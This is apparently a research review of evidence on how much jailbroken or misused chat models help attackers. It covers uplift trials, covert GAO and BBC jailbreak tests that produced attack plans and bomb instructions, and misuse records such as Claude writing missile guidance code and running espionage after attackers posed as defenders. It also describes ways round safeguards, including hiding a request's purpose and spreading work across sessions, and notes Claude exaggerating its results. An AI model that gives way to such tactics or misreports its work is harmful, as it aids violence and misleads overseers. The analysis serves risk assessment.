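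The reason is low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real effect. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result depends on only nine successes, so a few more in either group could have changed it noticeably.

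### Why the written and laboratory results differ

An obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down in full. A model can explain how to keep a sample sterile, but a beginner may still touch the wrong surface or fail to notice that the cells look unhealthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People probably learn such skills better by watching somebody's hands than by reading a description.

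Tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. Cloning was the only task on which the group with models did worse, partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could make fewer of these mistakes even if people got no better at learning manual skills.

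A model can also do nearly all of a written test, because a participant can paste in a question and hand back the answer without understanding it. In the laboratory, a person has to turn the answer into a series of actions, notice when one has failed and ask a sensible question about it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a bad reply. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one, and heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. As the trial went on, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

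The way the two studies measured success matters too. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to many separate questions, so a moderate improvement could show up in the average. Completing the core laboratory tasks required success at all three, so someone who made good progress with a model's help but failed at the last stage counted the same as someone who never started.

The age of the models can't explain much of the disagreement, because both studies used models from roughly the same period. The laboratory participants had slightly newer models overall, including GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Age does help explain why the written tests in 2025 showed a much clearer benefit than the RAND and OpenAI trials, which used older models. Both 2026 papers are also poor guides to what people could do with the models available at the end of 2026, because those models are far more capable. A new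 laboratory trial might find a larger benefit, particularly on tasks like cloning, where the earlier models made factual mistakes.

### Developers' own trials

AI companies also run trials before releasing a model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic tested novices over extended sessions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models in 2025, and found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

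Trials of a model before its release are informative about that model, but they have usually been very small. Zhang and colleagues give 8 to 10 participants as an example of the size of earlier studies. If ten people are split evenly into two groups, each person accounts for a fifth of their group's average, so one unusually able participant can create or hide an effect. Developers also tend to test one model at a time, whereas a real attacker could compare answers from several companies' models or switch to another when one refuses.

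### Whether the models could refuse

The trials differ in whether their participants had to deal with safeguards, and this affects what each one shows about jailbreaks.

| Trial | Safeguards | What is known about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | On, with guidance on jailbreaking | One model refused many detailed questions, and the other was more willing but slow to use |
| OpenAI, students | On, with training that covered common jailbreaks | A refusal or technical error in about 10% of conversations |
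| OpenAI, biologists | Special version of GPT-4 without refusals | A refusal or technical error in about 1% of conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | On | 10.4% of participants mentioned difficulty with safeguards |
| Hong and colleagues | Filters off | Not discussed as a cause of failure |

Refusals may largely explain why the models didn't help in RAND's trial. One team found its model "really hard to jailbreak", and others went back to Google. Teams with the second model got answers more easily, and one said it could easily get around the safeguards, but these teams' plans scored slightly lower on average. The teams gained little from models with safeguards in 2023, but the trial doesn't show what they could have done with unrestricted versions.

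RAND also added a team that was skilled at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Based on the team's chat records and interviews, Mouton and colleagues say that the team succeeded by reading published research carefully, and that its jailbreaking skill did not affect the result. The score may also be too high. Only four experts graded the plan, and they skipped the joint discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

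The OpenAI trial can't separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 without refusals, while the students used one with them. The students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the safeguards, and they gained less. But the biologists also knew more biology and asked more detailed questions. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to give both versions to people with similar backgrounds.

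Zhang and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion about safeguards, which is that they hardly reduce misuse. They base this on their report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting the information. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from an AI model's search for complaints about safeguards in notes that participants wrote after each task. The suggested topics for the notes included unhelpful or frustrating answers but not refusals specifically, so participants could easily have left refusals out. The published percentages also fit a total of 77 better than the study's 57 participants, which suggests that the analysis counted some people more than once.

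Even if nearly all participants got answers easily, they may not have jailbroken anything, because many of the questions were ordinary biology test questions that the models may simply have answered. On the long virology design task, however, two of the four models that the team tested without participants refused most or all of the prompts. The study is good evidence that released models with their safeguards on helped novices with these questions, but poor evidence of how well those safeguards would hold against a plainly harmful request.

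The laboratory trial comes closest to showing how much a successful jailbreak would have helped a novice in mid-2025. Its participants didn't have to get past any filters, so jailbreaking didn't slow them down or make the models' answers less accurate. The models had presumably kept their refusal training, but Hong and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to wrong answers and the difficulty of getting good ones. Since a jailbreak adds no ability, jailbroken versions of the same models would probably not have helped these participants much more. An attacker with more time, better materials or more skill with AI might still have done better.

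None of these trials directly measured the effect of a jailbreak. Doing so would require three groups of similar people working on the same harmless task: one with only the internet, one with an unrestricted model, and one with a model that refuses until they jailbreak it. The difference between the first two groups' results would show how much the unrestricted model helps, and the third group's results would show how much of that help people still get when they have to jailbreak the model.

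## Covert tests and expert checks of jailbroken attack plans

Several organisations have jailbroken commercial chatbots, asked them for help with an attack and had experts judge the result. The experts could say whether a plan would work, which automatic graders mostly can't. The tests are much less informative about whether the plans contained anything new, or whether an attacker could have done as well with a search engine. No trial with a control group has yet measured how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

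### Four covert tests by the GAO

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), the watchdog of the US Congress, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. These were the four most-used chat platforms as of April 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. The developers did not know about the tests. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the project was somewhat unusual for GAO, which normally reviews government work.

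After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran one test per platform. GAO withheld the prompts and technical details. It calls the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product wrote which plan.

All four platforms resisted to some degree, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators jailbroke them every time with common techniques. Each platform then produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Every plan included a method and a specific place, and three also suggested when to attack.

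Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said that one of the companies had discussed more than 300 of the agency's prompts with GAO. FedScoop reports that, by the company's count, a third of the prompts got benign answers, a third were refused, and others were redirected toward something less harmful. Walsh thought the company was almost showing off its safeguards, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

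If redirections also made up about a third of the answers, then by the company's count almost none were harmful. But the fractions are presumably rough, and a handful of harmful answers would have been enough. Some answers may also have been harmless individually and useful to an attacker only in combination. In that case the investigators did part of the recombining themselves, and a filter that checks one reply at a time would have had trouble detecting the harm.

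### How GAO checked the plans

GAO worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could safely check. Its investigators then did research, watched the suggested locations and interviewed specialists, including a bomb squad commander at a major city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an impact. GAO concluded that all four platforms had given enough information to plan and carry out an attack.

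The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan put roads in the wrong places, and that high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. Neither mistake changed GAO's verdict, and an attacker who visited the sites would probably have noticed the mistakes, as the investigators did. A plan can therefore be "viable" despite its errors if the person using it can fix them.

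In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the graders did not know which participants had used a model. GAO's experts lacked this protection against bias because every plan they reviewed came from a chatbot. They could judge whether a plan would work, but they had no plans written by people without AI for comparison.

One test per platform is enough to show that a jailbreak can produce such a plan, but not to estimate how often it will. An investigator with a 50% chance of success on each platform would still succeed on all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so the true success rate could be well below 100%. The rate also depends on persistence, because each test involved many prompts over several hours, and someone who gave up after the first few refusals would have got much less.

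The design can't rank the companies either. Anthropic's objection to comparing the models was reasonable, because some platforms had to plan a bombing and others an attack on the grid. A fair ranking would require testing every platform several times on both scenarios.

### Hours instead of weeks or months

The central finding, given in GAO's online summary, is that the information "wasn't new", but the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The claim is that the platforms recombined existing information, and it is alarming because of the time saved.

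The first half of the claim is plausible. Explosives and the weak points of electrical grids are old subjects with a large literature, and a bomb squad commander would probably recognise a standard method. But recognising a method does not trace a plan to its sources, and GAO does not list tracing among its checks. Researchers with complete access to a model's training data have struggled to show that an answer is new, and showing that every part of an answer is old is only somewhat easier.

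Some of the information was probably too recent to be in the training data. The two bombing plans suggested exact dates and times, chosen to fit scheduled public events. The platforms probably found the events through live web search, so GAO's results are better evidence of what an attacker could obtain in the spring of 2026 than of what the models' weights contained.

GAO measured the "hours" by timing the platforms, but the "weeks or months" are an estimate of how long the work would take without AI. In its account of its method, GAO describes prompts, expert checks and interviews with the companies, but doesn't mention any investigators who attempted the same plans with only a search engine. The estimate may come from the experts or from GAO's knowledge of past plots, and either would be some evidence. But past plotters may have been slow because they were hiding, short of money or undecided,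 which wouldn't have slowed a GAO investigator with a search engine.

The missing figure could change the conclusion in either direction. If a team with only a search engine had needed 30 hours, the platforms would have saved about 18 hours of work, which is useful to an attacker but much less than weeks. If the team had worked for two months and still failed, GAO's claim would understate the effect, because the platforms would have made possible something the team couldn't do without them.

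RAND's 2023 trial is the closest thing to a comparison. Teams with chat models planned a biological attack no better than teams with only the internet. This doesn't refute GAO, since the models were far weaker and a biological attack is much harder to plan than a bombing, but it shows why it matters to include a second group without chat models.

GAO could have added a comparison group with fairly little extra effort. A second set of investigators could have worked on the same two scenarios with a search engine and the same time limit, and the experts could have judged all the plans without knowing who had used AI. Until someone does this, the time saving is an informed guess, though it may well be right. Chat models plainly find and summarise information faster than a person can, and most people who use them for ordinary research would expect to save a good deal of time.

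The 12 hours also cover only the planning. An attacker would still have to buy materials, build something and travel, and faster planning doesn't shorten those steps much. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Hassan was less careful and said a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. The senator, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans early hearings on the risks of AI.

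### The companies' replies

Anthropic told GAO it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. According to ABC News, GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked. Anthropic also said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

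Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since the spring. That is a reasonable point about safeguards, but newer models are also more capable. A model that is harder to jailbreak may write a better plan once jailbroken, particularly if jailbreaks reduce strong models' accuracy as little as Anthropic's researchers found.

### A device that worked

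In April 2026, the BBC used publicly available techniques to get past the safeguards of several chatbots. Versions of Grok and Gemini gave step-by-step instructions for a homemade bomb. *BBC Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a licensed explosives specialist then followed the instructions and detonated the device at a controlled site. The headline of *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 2026) also makes the fair claim that experts "proved they worked".

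Building a device from the instructions is a much stronger check of their accuracy than a grader's score or even an expert's opinion. An expert may miss a mistake when reading them, but a device built from seriously wrong instructions will usually fail.

The explosion is no evidence that the instructions were new, because instructions copied from an old manual would have worked equally well. The BBC would have needed to look for the source of the chatbots' instructions to find out whether they were new. To test whether the chatbots had helped, it could also have given the specialist instructions that a researcher had found online without AI. If both devices had worked, the chatbots would have saved some searching at most.

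The specialist's skill also limits what the BBC's test can prove. Someone who works with explosives has tacit knowledge, and may fill a gap in the instructions or correct a bad step without thinking about it. The test therefore shows that the instructions were good enough for an expert, but a beginner might have failed or been hurt. The BBC could hardly have tested that safely, and the laboratory trial with novices used only harmless materials for the same reason.

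When the BBC tried the same techniques again four months later, most of the models refused. But in October, FAR.AI, an AI safety company in Silicon Valley, got past the safeguards with similar public techniques. Many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini, gave its researchers detailed information on making a bomb. Edward Yee of FAR.AI called the amount of detail "quite worrying".

The companies had most likely blocked particular jailbreaks without removing the underlying knowledge from their models. The October result also weakens the companies' assurances to GAO. Their safeguards may have improved a lot since the spring, but not enough to stop people from using publicly available methods. FAR.AI's evidence on accuracy is weaker than the BBC's, though, because a detailed answer can still be wrong.

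### Whether ordinary research would have found it

The Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, tested three platforms in 2025 and judged that ordinary research would probably have found the same content, a view similar to GAO's.

Such judgements are probably right in most cases, but hindsight can bias them. An analyst who has read a chatbot's answer can easily find the same facts online, because the answer supplies the names and technical terms to search for. Someone starting from nothing doesn't know those terms, and may not know that a particular problem exists, let alone that it has a standard solution. A fairer test would give the original question to people who haven't seen the answer, and measure how many find the information and how long they take.

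Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenage boys who seemed to be planning violence. They asked ten popular chatbots about targets and weapons directly, without using jailbreaks, and most of the chatbots helped. This is troubling evidence of how willing chatbots are to assist an apparently dangerous user, but it has little bearing on what a jailbreak reveals, because the chatbots that helped did so without one.

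### Ideas that surprised the experts

GAO and the Center for Internet Security both thought the chatbots had only repackaged known material. Several expert testers, including the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had a different impression. In accounts The New York Times published in 2026, they described models that produced original ideas.

The testers in these accounts know their subjects far better than an auditor or a journalist does, so the accounts deserve attention. These accounts are also the only evidence here that points toward new findings. The table compares them with the other tests.

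| Test | Design | Check on the answers | Group without AI | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | One jailbroken test on each of four platforms | Research, site visits and interviews with experts | None | Four viable plans, each in under 12 hours, from information that was not new |
| BBC | Public jailbreaks on several chatbots | A specialist built and detonated a device | None | Instructions from versions of Grok and Gemini worked |
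| FAR.AI | Similar jailbreaks six months later | Researchers read the answers | None | Many models still gave detailed instructions |
| Center for Internet Security | Tests of three platforms | The organisation's own judgement | None | Ordinary research would probably find the content |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Direct questions to ten chatbots, without jailbreaks | Researchers read the answers | None | Most of the chatbots helped |
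| Expert testers | Specialists questioned models | The testers' own knowledge | None | Models offered ideas of their own |

An idea that surprises an expert may be new, or it may come from a paper the expert never read. Someone who has run the station at Midford for thirty years might be surprised by a way of turning trains around that a railway in another country has used for decades. Biologists publish far more than anyone can keep up with, and a chat model has learned from a large part of it, including work in neighbouring fields. A model trained on a wider range of work will surprise specialists more often with ideas that aren't new.

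A seemingly original idea may be a hallucination. Experts can rule out ideas that contradict what they know, but many others sound reasonable and would still fail in a laboratory. Nobody can responsibly test an idea for a biological weapon to find out whether it works.

Selection is also a problem. Testers may ask a model hundreds of questions, and they naturally remember and retell the answers that alarmed them. A few striking answers out of hundreds could reflect real inventiveness or some luck, and readers can't tell which without knowing how many ideas were dull, impractical or wrong.

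Testers could do more to separate new ideas from ones that are only unfamiliar to them. Before a session, they and their colleagues could record every approach they can think of. Afterwards, specialists in neighbouring fields could search the literature for each surprising idea, ideally without knowing that it came from a model. Because some weapons research is secret, people with access to government archives would have to search those too. An idea that appeared in none of these sources would probably be new, though still not proved to work. The innovation scores in OpenAI's 2024 trial were a crude version of the first step, but GPT-4 is too old for readers to infer much from them about current models. Models that can solve famous open problems in mathematics may well have original ideas in biology.

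The accounts would still be worrying even if all the ideas turned out to be published somewhere. If a leading microbiologist hadn't come across an idea, an amateur with a search engine would have been very unlikely to find it and see its importance. The model could therefore have helped that amateur a great deal without producing any new knowledge.

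## Records of misuse by real users

Some people have asked chat models for help with real attacks, whereas testers stop before anyone gets hurt. Police, journalists and AI companies have documented several of these cases. Their records often include what the person asked and sometimes what happened afterwards, but usually not the model's answers. Much of the evidence comes from the company that sold the model.

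### The Las Vegas explosion

In January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger drove a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with explosives to the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself just before it blew up. The explosion left seven people with minor injuries, according to The News International. Police found that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT beforehand. According to the AI Incident Database, the questions they released were about explosives, how to set them off, and where to buy guns and fireworks legally along the route.

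Nothing suggests that Livelsberger used a jailbreak. The technology site 3DTested noted that the questions police showed were in plain English without the usual jailbreak wording, though police had not released all of them. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and warned against harmful or illegal activities.

That is easy to believe of a question about where fireworks are legal, but it is the company's own description. Fortune (2025) pointed out that week that the public knew what Livelsberger had asked but not what ChatGPT had answered. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare the answers with the results of a web search. The truck exploded, so the attack partly succeeded, but it is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. Livelsberger was a Green Beret, a member of the US Army's special forces, and may not have needed much help.

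### What OpenAI reported, and what a newspaper found

In October 2025, OpenAI reported on misuse by hackers and other organised users (OpenAI, 2025). It found "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities. It also said that the models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

Both statements may be true even if the models helped attackers a good deal. A model can save an attacker time on an old tactic without providing anything new. Many useful requests also aren't outright malicious. The Washington Times mentions accounts linked to China that asked for ideas for systems to monitor social media conversations, which a marketing firm might also want. Users may not need a jailbreak for requests like that.

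The Wall Street Journal reported on July 25, 2026 that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT since the summer of 2025 how to build biological weapons or make poisons, and that some got step-by-step guides (summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*). OpenAI employees said that even high school biology students could follow the guides. OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in this area, then lowered the rating in autumn 2025. It suspended the users' accounts but did not report the users to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

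It isn't clear how many of these users got past safeguards and how many got an answer just by asking. The Journal reported that executives had told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers. Some of the guides may therefore have come from a model that answered too readily, without a jailbreak.

CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) calls the answers workable. In the 2025 laboratory trial, however, models made factual mistakes even on the harmless tasks. None of these exchanges is known to have led to an attack. Many of the users may have been curious or testing the model, and the number who meant harm is unknown.

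The Decoder treats it as an open question whether the chatbot added new risks or only made existing information easier to find. Analysts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, take a middle position. They think such conversations show chat models helping users combine open-source information into a coherent plan and check whether it is feasible, which mostly benefits people who already have some relevant background. This recombination of existing information fits what GAO concluded from its own tests.

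### Weapons and biology in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including six involving conventional weapons and five involving biology. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

One group in northern Yemen was working on three rocket and missile programmes, including a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. The group used Claude in place of human engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises a rocket. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through because the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions.

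The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever produced a working weapon. The apparent failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code, since a rocket can fail for many reasons unrelated to software.

Some of what the group used was public, including an open-source autopilot that Claude helped adapt to the group's hardware. Presumably nobody had written exactly that adapted code before, but a competent engineer could have. Anthropic says that the people in its weapons development cases already had the expertise and the hardware. Claude seems to have helped more by doing work than by revealing secret information.

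The table compares this case with one of the other weapons cases and the five in biology.

| Users | What they got from Claude | What the safeguards did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Guidance and control software | Blocked many requests but not all | A test firing that appears to have failed |
| Freelance developers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Failed to keep out users from a blocked region | Tests in simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
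| A platform serving virologists | Editing of research documents, and code for the platform | Blocked a grant application on making a virus more dangerous | The platform sent refused requests to other models, and the research went on |
| A bird flu researcher | Help with study design, data analysis and writing | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Plans at a very early stage |
| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | A complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour | Did not block it | Not known |
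| Two toxin researchers | Help with designing venoms and toxins on a computer | Mostly did not intervene, by design | Not known |

Several of these users got around Anthropic's ban on customers in their region. This gave them access to the model but didn't change what it would answer, so it was not a jailbreak. In the last two rows, the users mostly got help because the filter was not meant to stop them. Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were working scientists whose research could lead to medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

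Scientists like these are more likely than a novice to get something new out of a model, because they work on questions that nobody has answered yet. For example, Claude drafted the central hypothesis of the grant application, though a hypothesis still has to be tested. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, got mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning studies. However, that researcher used old models, while the grant application came from Claude Opus 5.

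### Cyberattacks, where the model does the work

A person who gets weapons advice from a model still has to carry it out. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work itself by running commands on the victim's computers and responding to the results. The attacker may never read or understand the details, so the model's abilities matter more than the information it reveals.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* (Adamski, Joyce and Ames, 2025) describes a campaign in which AI worked autonomously across nearly all stages. AI CERTs reports that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation.

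In this case, the attackers got past Claude's refusals by persuading it that it was doing defensive security work. Anthropic said that they targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did more of the work than models had in earlier campaigns, but the methods were familiar and relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its results and presented public information as an important discovery.

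By September 2026, according to Anthropic, this way of working had spread from state agencies to criminals and lone individuals. One French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly European political organisations, media outlets and their software suppliers. A criminal group went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers stood out by how well they organised the models' work, and no longer by their technical skill.

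The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the agency's explanation is that attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks are faster, more persistent and cheaper. But the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

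Jailbreaks play a small part in many of these attacks. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that attackers often use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target, asked the model to find a way in, and gave hardly any further instructions. The model found and exploited a very common type of flaw within 90 minutes.

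The NCSC's judgement may not hold for long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest staged test.

### Unknown flaws in real attacks

By the spring of 2026, models had found unknown software flaws in authorised work, and a report of criminal use soon followed. On May 11, Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case of its kind. The flaw let an attacker get around two-factor authentication, the second check that many services add to a password.

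The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably hindered it. Google also reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which fixed it. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) adds that Google didn't identify the model but did not think it was Google's own Gemini. Without knowing the model, nobody can say whether the group needed a jailbreak.

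The French-speaking activist got further, usually breaking in through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs a large share of the world's websites. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit, which worked against at least four sites. Anthropic mentions stolen access keys but no jailbreak, and does not say whether Claude or the activist first noticed the flaw. If the activist noticed it first, Claude supplied only the programming.

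A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan province had Claude look for flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Similar work on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also tried to break into government organisations that used some of the equipment it was studying, but Anthropic doesn't report that it got in through any of the new flaws.

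These cases are the best evidence that attackers have obtained something from a model that was not already public. They are consistent with Anthropic's statement in the same report that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, because known techniques can uncover unknown flaws. They are also compatible with the NCSC's judgement, which describes the incidents it has seen since September. The NCSC could have missed some, because an attack through an unknown flaw is harder to recognise than one through a flaw with a published fix.

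### What the records leave out

AI companies decide which cases to publish, and they may prefer those that make them look vigilant. They have little reason to publicize the ones they handled badly. OpenAI knew about the users who had asked for poisons and biological weapons, but the cases became widely known only after a newspaper reported them. Anthropic admits that its cases aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

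The records also exclude users who went undetected, who were probably more careful. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a malicious purpose tend to be unsophisticated, while skilled ones make their requests look like ordinary research. Some of the virologists used Claude through services that keep no copies of conversations. An expert who quietly got a dangerous new idea from a model would be among the least likely people to appear in a threat report.

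A company that does detect misuse may see only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The virology platform did this automatically, so Anthropic could see the requests that Claude refused but not what the other models answered. Companies also can't see what people do offline, which is why most of the "not known" entries appear in the table.

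Open models leave even less evidence. Anyone who downloads one can run it on a private computer, and its developer gets no record of what they ask. Investigators may recover a conversation from a seized laptop or an exposed server, but otherwise they can only examine the damage. The NCSC named cheap open models as part of the reason for the rise in attacks, so developers have no record of a lot of current misuse. Banning people from a commercial service can also leave the provider unable to see what they do next. By the time Anthropic banned the group in Yemen, the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

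Even a complete record would not show what the attacker would have done without AI. Anthropic tries to estimate uplift in its cyber cases from the speed, scale and depth of each attack, but it has no comparison group of attackers who used only the internet. Investigators can compare an attack with earlier ones by similar people, though this works better in some cases than in others. A lone activist would probably have struggled to target 42 organisations without a model, while a special forces soldier could quite possibly have blown up a truck without one.

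## The disagreement over how to judge the harm

Two people can accept all of this evidence and still disagree about how harmful a jailbreak is, because they compare the model's answer with different things. Suppose a jailbroken model correctly explains how to make a known weapon, and every fact in its answer is in some library. One person thinks this does little harm, because the attacker could have gone to the library. The other thinks it does a lot, because this attacker would never have found the right books.

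### If the information is already public

Van hamme's essay *Jailbreaking*, from a security group at KU Leuven in Belgium, comes close to the view that public information makes a jailbreak harmless. It argues that a successful jailbreak currently "provides little information that is not readily available through other means", such as search engines, textbooks and online communities. It also argues that attackers prefer the easiest route, and that anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one. Van hamme therefore considers the real-world effect of jailbreaks relatively modest, and partly sympathises with companies that don't worry about them.

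Van hamme also says that "this situation is temporary", because more capable models will do more harm when their safeguards fail, especially once they control systems such as payments and email. The essay is undated, but the newest works it cites are from 2024, and some of the change it predicts has already happened. When a model breaks into a company's computers by itself, it has done the attacker's work, so it hardly matters whether the methods were public. The point about downloadable models holds only for tasks they do about as well as commercial models.

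The main objection is that public information can still be out of a particular person's reach. One trial result supports both sides. Models gave novices no advantage on the virology task for which everyone had the main published paper, which suggests that a model adds little once someone has the right document. But an expert had chosen that paper, and an attacker working alone wouldn't have that help.

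### The risk a model adds

Measuring what the model adds is the obvious way to settle such arguments. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by existing technologies, such as web search, or by other models. The paper is about open models, but the same reasoning applies to a jailbroken commercial model because it puts an attacker in a similar position.

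Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much risk there was already, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the model adds, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Scam emails show why the existing defences matter. A model may write convincing ones, but spam filters will stop many of them, just as they stop many written by people.

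Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The six don't show, on their own, that open models increase the risk, but Kapoor and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong.

The method can also show that a risk is high. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models add considerably to the problem of fake sexual images, because they let people without editing skills make images of a specific person. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no malicious users who had done this with an open model. By 2026, attackers were using commercial models to find unknown flaws and cheap open ones to exploit common flaws. A finding of low marginal risk therefore goes out of date quickly, as Kapoor and colleagues expected.

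The method requires comparing models with existing tools, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm a model will do later, since users may retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

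A harder problem is choosing what to compare the model with. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because an attacker could use the other company's model instead. Yet the two models together may have added a great deal. Likewise, Anthropic's finding that weaker public models could identify the same software flaws as a jailbroken Fable 5 is good evidence that the jailbreak added little to what attackers had in June 2026, but it doesn't show how much AI models as a group had added.

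The same thing can happen over time. If each of ten successive models raises attackers' success rate by a tenth, no single release looks alarming, but the rate ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰). Making two comparisons solves this problem. A company deciding how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak should compare it with what else attackers can use today. Someone measuring how much AI has changed the danger should compare with a fixed point, such as the internet without AI models. Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, so the fault is in how people use marginal risk, not in the idea itself.

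They also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits and covers only known kinds of risk. A truly new finding could create a danger with no existing level of risk to measure or defence to list.

### Old to the world, new to the asker

Others think that selecting and assembling public facts, and correcting a user's mistakes, is itself the harm. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can reduce the expertise a malicious user needs by combining and interpreting complex information from the internet and tailoring their advice to that user's purpose. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Much of the knowledge needed for that is probably in print, but few people can tell which piece of it explains a particular failure. The US Government Accountability Office relies on the same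 idea when it warns about attack plans built from old information.

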